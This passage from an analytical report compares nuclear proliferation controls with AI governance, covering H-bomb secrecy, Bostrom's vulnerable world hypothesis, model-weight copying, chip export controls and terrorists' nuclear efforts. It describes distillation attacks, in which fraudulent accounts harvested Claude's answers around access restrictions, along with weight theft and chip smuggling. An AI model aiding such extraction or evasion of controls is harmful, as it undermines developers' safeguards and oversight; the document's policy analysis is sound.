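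The secret came out despite the injunction. Dimitri Rotow, who had designed a bomb as a student, found a government report with sensitive information about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, where the magazine was based, printed a letter with information similar to Morland's. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The injunction had made the article famous and delayed it by about half a year.

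### Why the bombs did not follow

By the end of 1979 anyone could read about the basic principles of both atomic and hydrogen bombs, but the 15 or 20 nuclear powers Kennedy had warned of never appeared. Nautilus counts only five new nuclear powers since the experiment began: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs and later dismantled them.

The scarcity of fissile material explains much of this, but not all of it. Morland's article was of no practical use to anyone without fissile material, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. But Japan and Germany have for decades had the industry and scientists to make the material, and they chose not to build a bomb, partly because they had American protection. Scarcity matters most for poor countries and private groups, which might want a bomb but can't build the plants to make fissile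 material.

Not all the knowledge spread, either. Morland published the principle of a weapon but not the engineering needed to build one, and the Livermore team's design is still secret. Frank thinks even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer. Designers learn a great deal that nobody writes down, both from practice and from senior colleagues. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the biggest barrier to proliferation, but finds it hard to fault the government for also keeping design information secret.

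### A bomb made of glass and batteries

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, so scarce material is no longer a barrier. After the first few cities were destroyed, people would flee cities, and governments would find the political will for measures that had seemed impossible. They would ban glass production, seize batteries and magnets, and punish possession harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot. Police would raid homes, reward informers and monitor everyone's communications.

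In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The destruction might end only when nobody could build a bomb from what was left. If civilisation later recovered, people would remember the method or rediscover it.

The thought experiment illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology, unless the world greatly improves its ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

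Halting technology would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and disastrous in itself. The general remedy would therefore be strong global governance and very effective policing, with real-time surveillance of everyone. Narrower measures could deal with some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own synthesis machines.

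### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether the world is moving towards easy nukes. Many people in the technology industry say that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage, but Hanson had not seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single invention could create the danger without any earlier trend.

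*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes and that faster progress brings them sooner. If nuclear explosions were easy to produce, people might live far apart or in blast-resistant buildings. Such antidotes are hard to believe in, and they might come too late. The argument works better for software, because a model that finds a flaw can also help repair it.

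The essay's objection to global surveillance is stronger. It points out that states have carried out many of the deadliest mass killings in history, and estimates that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's population. A world government that watched everyone could destroy its opponents, and no rival state could stop it.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* suggests that repression might also create more people who want to cause destruction. Ćirković illustrates this with a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that stopped nine attacks in ten would not reduce the number of successful attacks if it made people attempt ten times as many. The size of this effect is unknown. As an alternative, Ćirković proposes opposing totalitarianism and mapping possible technologies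 so that governments can find the dangerous ones before anybody invents them.

### Why a model is easier to copy than a bomb

AI resembles the real bomb while a company is training a model, and comes closer to Bostrom's imaginary one once the weights leave the company. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce, specialised chips, usually running for months. Much of the general method is public, but following it also takes money and engineers who have trained large models, and few organisations have all three.

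The finished model is only a file. If it has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer it in about two and a quarter hours.

| | Nuclear bomb | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to make one | Three able physicists produced a design in three years | Much of the method is public, but success takes practical experience |
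| Making the first one | Needs fissile material from costly plants | Needs tens of thousands of chips for months |
| Making another | Needs as much fissile material again | Takes a few hours of copying |
| Stealing one | Gives the thief one bomb | Gives the thief as many copies as they want |

Designing a bomb is easier than obtaining the scarce fissile material, and every new weapon needs more of that material. Training an AI model also takes scarce hardware, but the trained model can be copied without repeating the training.

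A thief does not need to understand the model either. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and learn how to make the weapon. But a model's weights already contain the result of the developers' skill and all the computing used in training. Running the model may take only one or two servers with specialised chips, which many companies rent out by the hour.

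This still falls short of easy nukes. Bostrom's glass and battery would be a complete weapon, whereas a model gives advice or carries out tasks on a computer. Someone who wants to make a pathogen with its help still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Hacking is closer to the thought experiment because an attacker may need little more than the model and an internet connection, but a typical cyberattack does far less damage than a nuclear explosion.

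### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can do it too, by sending a model many questions and collecting the answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which is few enough for many of them to pass as ordinary customers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected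 its models' answers. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Google published similar evidence.

All three American companies compete with the developers they accused, and they benefit if people attribute Chinese progress to copying. Their evidence shows large-scale collection of answers, but it is much harder to say how much the resulting models gained. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's accusation, and outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from Claude rather than from Moonshot's own research.

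Distillation is more limited than stealing the weights. The imitator still needs chips and a reasonably good model to train, and usually gets a weaker model than the original. The imitator also can't train directly on answers that the original model's guardrails block, so guardrails against hacking requests make hacking skills harder to copy. If a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't collect its answers at all. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent to distillation, since a bomb doesn't produce answers that another country could use to learn how to make plutonium.

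A developer who wants to keep a capability from spreading therefore has several things to protect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes tracking AI chips and preventing smuggling, keeping dangerous weights away from rogue actors, and stopping those actors from using dangerous capabilities through the developer's own service. These defences cannot fully replace one another. Chip controls make it harder to train a rival model but do little to stop someone from running a stolen one, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

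## Controls on fissile material and on AI chips

Secrecy about bomb designs could not keep the number of nuclear states low for long, so governments have concentrated on controlling fissile material. Some researchers want to control AI chips in a similar way, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

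The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the details of the bargain. The five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Article III bars every member from supplying states outside the five with fissile material, or with specialised equipment for making it, unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right". Article VI commits all members to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline.

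Members can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in January 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Article IV made the treaty attractive, but it also left a large gap, because a country may lawfully enrich uranium or extract plutonium under inspection and stop just short of a weapon. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grants programme on nuclear weapons, writes in Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some of this ability as a hedge.

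### How inspectors account for the material

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, and a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often at its member states' expense, so the threshold reflects the agency's budget as well as the amount a bomb needs.

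Inspectors also have limited time. The glossary estimates that a prepared bomb-maker could turn highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days. Pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks, and material in spent fuel one to three months. Uranium below 20 percent would take three to twelve months, because the bomb-maker would have to enrich it further.

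The accounting itself resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured material would be zero. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples.

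For two decades, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 182 states with comprehensive safeguards, of which 137 also had the protocol. For 75 of those 137, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material, not only what the government had declared, was in peaceful use. The IAEA says it reached these conclusions with a little over 3,000 inspections at some 1,300 facilities.

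### Why forecasters expected many more nuclear states

President Kennedy's warning of 1963 drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Asterisk lists the eight countries that McNamara thought might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, two of today's nine nuclear states, were not on the list.

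The forecasters had some reason for pessimism. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, observed in 1960 that every country able to build a bomb had done so. But three countries is a small sample, and most governments able to build a bomb after that decided not to.

Robichaud gives much of the credit to those decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that stayed non-nuclear and pressured those that wavered. After India's test, exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would supply only under safeguards. Material control supported this diplomacy by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build and a secret programme easier to notice, which gave other governments time to offer protection or threaten sanctions. It did not stop North Korea, whose government was willing to accept almost any hardship to get a bomb.

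AI companies have much less reason to hold back than governments considering nuclear weapons. Sweden could decide not to build a bomb without losing any profit, but a company with enough chips expects to make money by training a better model. Chip controls would therefore have to work against nearly everyone's commercial interest, while nuclear controls have mostly had to restrain governments that were already hesitating.

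### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

Every member's obligations remained in force after the review conference failed in May 2026, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty still has 191 parties, who will next review it in 2031.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the breakdown largely to one sentence in the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites had disappeared. Meanwhile, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals. Nakamitsu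 warned them not to assume that other countries would keep their own commitments regardless.

Inspectors' loss of access in Iran matters more for material control than a missing document. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts Iran's stockpile in June 2025 at 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and inspectors have not been allowed into those sites since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

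Inspectors can measure uranium very precisely, but only where a government lets them in. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026, more than ten such quantities in Iran had gone unchecked for seventeen months. The IAEA had warned in January that without access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material (IAEA, 2026). Iran answers that monitoring cannot go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

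### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme for its bomb. From the late 1980s he and a group of businessmen sold the technology to other governments.

| Buyer | Period | Main purchases |
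|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to the mid-1990s | Centrifuge drawings and parts for about 500 machines |
| North Korea | The 1990s and early 2000s | About two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more, an order for 10,000 of a better model, and a bomb design |

The network got around controls on fissile material by selling the means of making it. It bought or made parts in countries with weak export laws or careless enforcement, and shipped many of them through Dubai under misleading descriptions. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, apparently without its managers knowing what the parts were for.

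American and British intelligence had been watching for several years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya, and searchers found thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Libya, already in secret talks with both governments, renounced its weapons programmes in December and handed over its equipment and the bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him.

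Libya had spent an estimated $100 million or more without producing any useful enriched uranium, because it lacked the engineers to make the centrifuges work. Iran had the engineers, and its present stockpile comes from a programme that began with Khan's designs. Robichaud judges that export controls held up surprisingly well even against this network. That judgement is fair in that none of the network's customers had made a bomb with its centrifuge technology by the time it collapsed (North Korea's first bombs used plutonium), but too generous given how much the network sped up the Iranian and North Korean programmes.

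The affair also exposed a legal gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, and many of them had no law against a private dealer's trade in centrifuge parts. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to every country, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Governments must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts by such actors to get these weapons, account for and guard related materials, and control exports and borders.

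A committee collects reports on what each country has done and arranges help for those that need it, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing. The resolution emphasized non-state actors partly as a precaution, since all of Khan's known customers were governments, and known cases of trafficking in nuclear material have involved far less than a significant quantity.

### Chips compared with fissile material

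In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. Chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and withhold from a buyer, and very few companies can make them. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those. Hatz places this work among several proposals that treat the chip supply chain as AI's counterpart to fissile material.

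| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Enrichment and reprocessing plants in more than a dozen countries | One company in Taiwan makes most of them |
| Counting | Kilograms, with some measurement error | Individual chips, which can carry serial numbers |
| Detecting large-scale activity | A small centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary building | A training site needs tens or hundreds of megawatts |
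| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | About five or six years in a data centre |
| Civilian use | Most reactors use uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | Harmless and dangerous models use the same chips |
| After the first product | Another bomb needs as much material again | A trained model runs on a few chips |

Chip manufacture is more concentrated than uranium enrichment has been at any time since the 1940s. AI Frontiers, though critical of the nuclear comparison, reports that Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

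Large training sites are also easier to find than centrifuge plants. A plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year may draw only a few hundred kilowatts, while a training site can use as much electricity as a small city. A developer could spread the chips over several sites, but communication between them would be slower.

The short life of chips also makes controls more effective. Plutonium stolen in 1990 would still work in a bomb today, but smuggled chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. A successful control therefore weakens a rival a little more each year if the rival can't replace its chips.

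Civilian use makes chips much harder to control than fissile material. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent in a country without nuclear weapons knows something is badly wrong, because power stations normally use uranium at 3 to 5 percent. But an inspector cannot tell by examining a chip whether it is training a medical model or one that will write exploits. A government could use a register to track where chips are, but someone would still have to check what they are being used for.

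### How many chips it takes

The number of chips in a training run follows from a simple division:

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *t*)

Here *C* is the total number of calculations, *s* is a chip's top speed in calculations per second, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Nvidia's B200 chip can do at most about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip does about 7.8 × 10^21 calculations in 100 days, so a training run of Grok 4's size needs about 64,000 chips to finish in that time.

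In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million processors of the B200's generation in a year. Nvidia counted each B200 as two processors, so the figure corresponds to about three million chips. Running a model takes far fewer, since a server with eight B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters.

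| Task | B200 chips | Share of three million |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model of Grok 4's size in 100 days | 64,000 | 2.1 percent |
| Train the same model in a year | 18,000 | 0.6 percent |
| Run 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model | 8,000 | 0.3 percent |
| Run one copy | 8 | 0.0003 percent |

These shares are rough because training runs and chip sales have both grown since 2025, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large for that to matter. A government that tracked 99 percent of the chips sold could still make a 100-day run of this size difficult to hide. The untracked 1 percent would be 30,000 chips, enough to run 3,750 copies of a stolen or downloaded model. Those chips could also train the model in about seven months, so a developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer.

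The computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance is also shrinking, whereas the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for nuclear material since 1980. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. At that rate, the 64,000 chips would become 8,000 after two years and 1,000 after four, even without faster hardware. A fixed limit on training compute would soon miss the models it was meant to cover.

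### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly slower versions that stayed within the limits, and the government banned their export to China a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Governments that export nuclear technology have also let commercial interests weaken their controls, but they have not openly taken a share of the revenue in exchange for approving sales.

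AI chips, unlike fissile material, can be used remotely. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet without importing anything. A later measure, the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The interim rule takes effect on publication, and data centres already providing such computing have 90 days to get a licence.

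The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The department threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. Chip smugglers rely on third countries, as Khan's network did, because controls between two countries are easily avoided through a third.

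There is good evidence of smuggling but no reliable total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The network's members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

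By the same formula, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 145,000 H100s. If the think tank's central figure is right, the chips smuggled in a single year were nearly enough for one such run, though they were spread among many buyers. Smuggling on that scale is still a serious failure of control, since the IAEA worries about amounts of fissile material that could make a single bomb.

### Verification and the case for hardware control

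Export controls keep chips from some countries, but they don't limit what anyone does with the chips they have. An agreement to restrict dangerous training would also need inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) studied how governments had verified one another's compliance with nuclear agreements, and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable if governments prepare early. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA's history supports this advice. It could strengthen its inspections after the discovery in Iraq because it already had inspectors, agreements and data.

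*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to propose a system meant to make a worldwide pause possible. A global register would list every advanced chip and record each change of owner, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identity. Built-in limits could stop chips from joining large clusters without permission. Experts would regularly lower the threshold for scrutiny as training became more efficient. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

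Most of these plans copy the treaty's restrictions more closely than its rewards. Hatz describes one exception, "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 and named after Eisenhower's programme. Its members would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict non-members' access to chips. Without some share of the benefits, countries that can't make chips have little reason to help police them.

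### Which objections apply to training

AI Frontiers argues against the parallel on the grounds that AI has a wide range of uses, lacks an ingredient that governments can withhold, and increases in value gradually. The strength of each objection depends on whether the aim is to control training or a model already in circulation.

Chip controls can burden nearly every industry, because nearly every industry uses chips. For training, a high threshold removes much of this burden. Very few organisations can gather tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a government could inspect those organisations and leave everyone else alone. No such threshold exists for released weights, because a hospital and a criminal gang might each run the same model on eight chips.

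AI Frontiers' claim that AI has no scarce ingredient comparable to fissile material is too pessimistic about the present but probably right about the longer term. Chips are scarce enough today to slow a developer down. But Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms halve the number needed about every eight months. Uranium enrichment has not become easier at that rate, which is partly why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century. The article accepts that export controls can delay competitors, and asks what governments would do with the extra time.

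Controls on AI training are less effective than controls on fissile material because a developer with fewer or older chips can still train a useful model, while a country with half the plutonium it needs cannot build a bomb. Some capabilities that matter for misuse do have a threshold, however, such as the ability to complete an attack on a company's network rather than stopping halfway. Delaying a developer from reaching that threshold gives defenders time, even if the developer eventually reaches it.

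Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro in Beijing after four years of American chip controls, and it matched a restricted American model within seven months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how many chips the company had or how it got them. Even so, the case rules out the strongest hope for chip controls, that they would keep dangerous abilities away from other countries for years.

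### Which objections apply only to released weights

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods. One reason, according to CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, is that border officers can open a crate of chips but can't inspect a download in the same way.

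The American government long treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the program's code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, so that people overseas could scan it. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

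None of this is an argument against counting chips. It applies fully to open-weight models and stolen weights, and partly to a model that stays on its developer's own machines. The government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because customers never held a copy of it. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order was still hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

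AI Frontiers adds that good open-weight models would give governments less reason to stockpile controlled chips. Criminals and terrorists likewise don't need chips to train a frontier model if they can download one. Chip controls can affect them only at an earlier stage, by limiting how many developers can make such a model and therefore how many must agree not to publish it. So few developers can do this now that governments could negotiate with each of them, but if even one publishes its weights, the others' restraint becomes much less useful.

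## Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda: terrorists who sought a nuclear bomb

Two non-state actors had already tried hard to get a nuclear bomb when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried in the early 1990s. Al-Qaeda began trying in about 1993 and lost its best chance when the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a set of case studies for the US Air Force, found that no other terrorist group had been as committed to getting one. Both groups had money and a safe place to work, but there is no evidence that either obtained fissile material.

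### Aum Shinrikyo's search for a weapon

Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder, began as a yoga and meditation teacher. In 1990 he and his followers ran for the Japanese parliament and did very badly, and soon afterwards he began advocating violence. He preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would begin in 1995 and set off Armageddon, and that only his followers would survive.

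Estimates of Aum's wealth reach about a billion dollars. The cult recruited more than 300 scientists, many by offering a well-equipped laboratory and the freedom to do original research. Most had studied medicine, biology or biochemistry. RAND found nobody among them who was clearly a nuclear physicist, and it describes many of them as second-rate. By contrast, the Livermore physicists who designed a bomb from public sources in the 1960s were among the best young physicists in America.

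Aum first tried to buy a weapon in Russia, where security at nuclear sites was poor after the recent Soviet collapse. Asahara led a delegation to Moscow in 1992 and met the vice-president and the speaker of parliament. Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. At its height Aum may have had 35,000 Russian followers, some of them reportedly at the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre with hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior aide to Asahara, visited Russia eight times in 1994. Police later found a notebook in which he had written "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million, though it is unclear whether he ever discussed that price with a seller.

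Nobody sold Aum a warhead. The Russians may have suspected that Aum was working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of arming a foreign cult, or Aum's contacts may not have been powerful enough. Those contacts reportedly did help Aum get formulas for chemical weapons, so Russian officials who were willing to take the cult's money seem to have treated nuclear weapons differently.

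The cult also looked for its own uranium. In 1993 it bought a sheep farm at Banjawarn in Western Australia, took out mineral licences through two front companies and sent 25 people there with mining equipment. They found little uranium, and Australia later refused to let key members back in. Even a rich deposit would not have helped much, because Aum had no means of separating out the uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of it, so the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity would have to be extracted from at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium.

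### The turn to sarin

Aum worked on biological and chemical weapons at the same time. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, its members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks in 1990, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

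Nerve agents suited the cult better than biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who studied Aum with a team of researchers, explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that people acquire only by doing it, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study of the cult's programmes, drew on accounts from key insiders.

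On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. More people would have died if the sarin had been purer and the attackers had spread it better.

Asahara had promised that Armageddon would begin that year, and according to RAND, he needed something dramatic to happen and used the weapon he had. The cult also expected police raids and wanted to disrupt them. A nuclear programme that might have taken a decade was of no use to him for either purpose. Aum failed at the first step, getting a weapon or the material for one, and then gave up because something easier was available.

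Lack of information was never Aum Shinrikyo's main difficulty. In 2000, after the cult had re-formed under another name, Japanese police found that it had collected data on nuclear facilities in Russia, Ukraine, China, South Korea and Taiwan, some of it by breaking into classified networks. A spokesman for the cult said it only wanted to be ready for accidents.

### Al-Qaeda's purchases in Sudan

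Osama bin Laden lived in Sudan from the early 1990s until 1996, protected by a government that needed his money. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, told an American court in February 2001 that the group had sent him in 1993 to meet a man near Khartoum who was selling uranium, supposedly from South Africa. Al-Qaeda was willing to pay $1.5 million. Al-Fadl did not know whether the sale went through, but said bin Laden was "very serious" about it.

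Other deals were plainly frauds. Mamdouh Salim, who handled nuclear purchases for bin Laden, was offered low-grade reactor fuel that was useless for a weapon. Sellers also tricked the group into paying for "red mercury", a supposed nuclear explosive that does not exist. Al-Qaeda's buyers weren't physicists and could not easily test the material themselves. They could hardly send it to an independent laboratory or report the sellers for fraud.

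### The meetings with Pakistani scientists

Al-Qaeda, which the Taliban sheltered in Afghanistan, looked for nuclear experts there. In August 2001, a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September, bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had worked in Pakistan's nuclear programme for 38 years, and a colleague, Abdul Majeed. Bin Laden said he had access to radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group, but Mahmood told him it was unsuitable for a nuclear weapon.

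George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later wrote that Mahmood said getting fissile material was the hardest part of making a bomb, and that bin Laden asked what came next if he already had it. Some analysts think the Pakistanis gave al-Qaeda a rough plan, including the names of suppliers. But Mahmood had spent most of his career on the civilian side and probably could not have designed a weapon himself. He may have been more useful to bin Laden as a recruiter of other scientists, though the American invasion left him little time for that.

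The invasion also produced the best evidence of how far al-Qaeda had got. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes the discovery of laboratories for chemical and biological agents, plans for producing nerve agents, and videotapes of cyanide experiments. Harmouch concludes that the group's interest was more than theoretical.

The nuclear papers were much less impressive. David Albright, a physicist who examined a document called "Superbomb" found in Kabul, concluded that its designs would not have worked as an atomic bomb even with plutonium. An American official said al-Qaeda could not have made use of real plans even if someone had handed them over. Al-Qaeda may have removed or destroyed other papers before it fled, so these may not be its best work.

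Bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that he had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and his deputy later claimed to have bought "suitcase bombs" in Central Asia. Nobody has found evidence of either. Mowatt-Larssen, the former intelligence officer who led the American investigation after 2001, still took the group more seriously than many outsiders did. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* set out a detailed timeline of the group's efforts. According to the Deccan Herald, he argued that al-Qaeda had pursued several routes at once and had held out for a large attack when it could easily have carried out small ones.

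A British official interviewed for the RAND study saw the many parallel projects as a weakness, because they divided the group's effort. Like Aum, al-Qaeda failed to get the material. It would probably have failed at the next step too, because after eight years of trying it had no team comparable to Livermore's and no credible design.

### What smugglers have had to sell

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database records cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Countries reported 4,626 such incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

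| Kind of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8 percent |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 | 24 percent |
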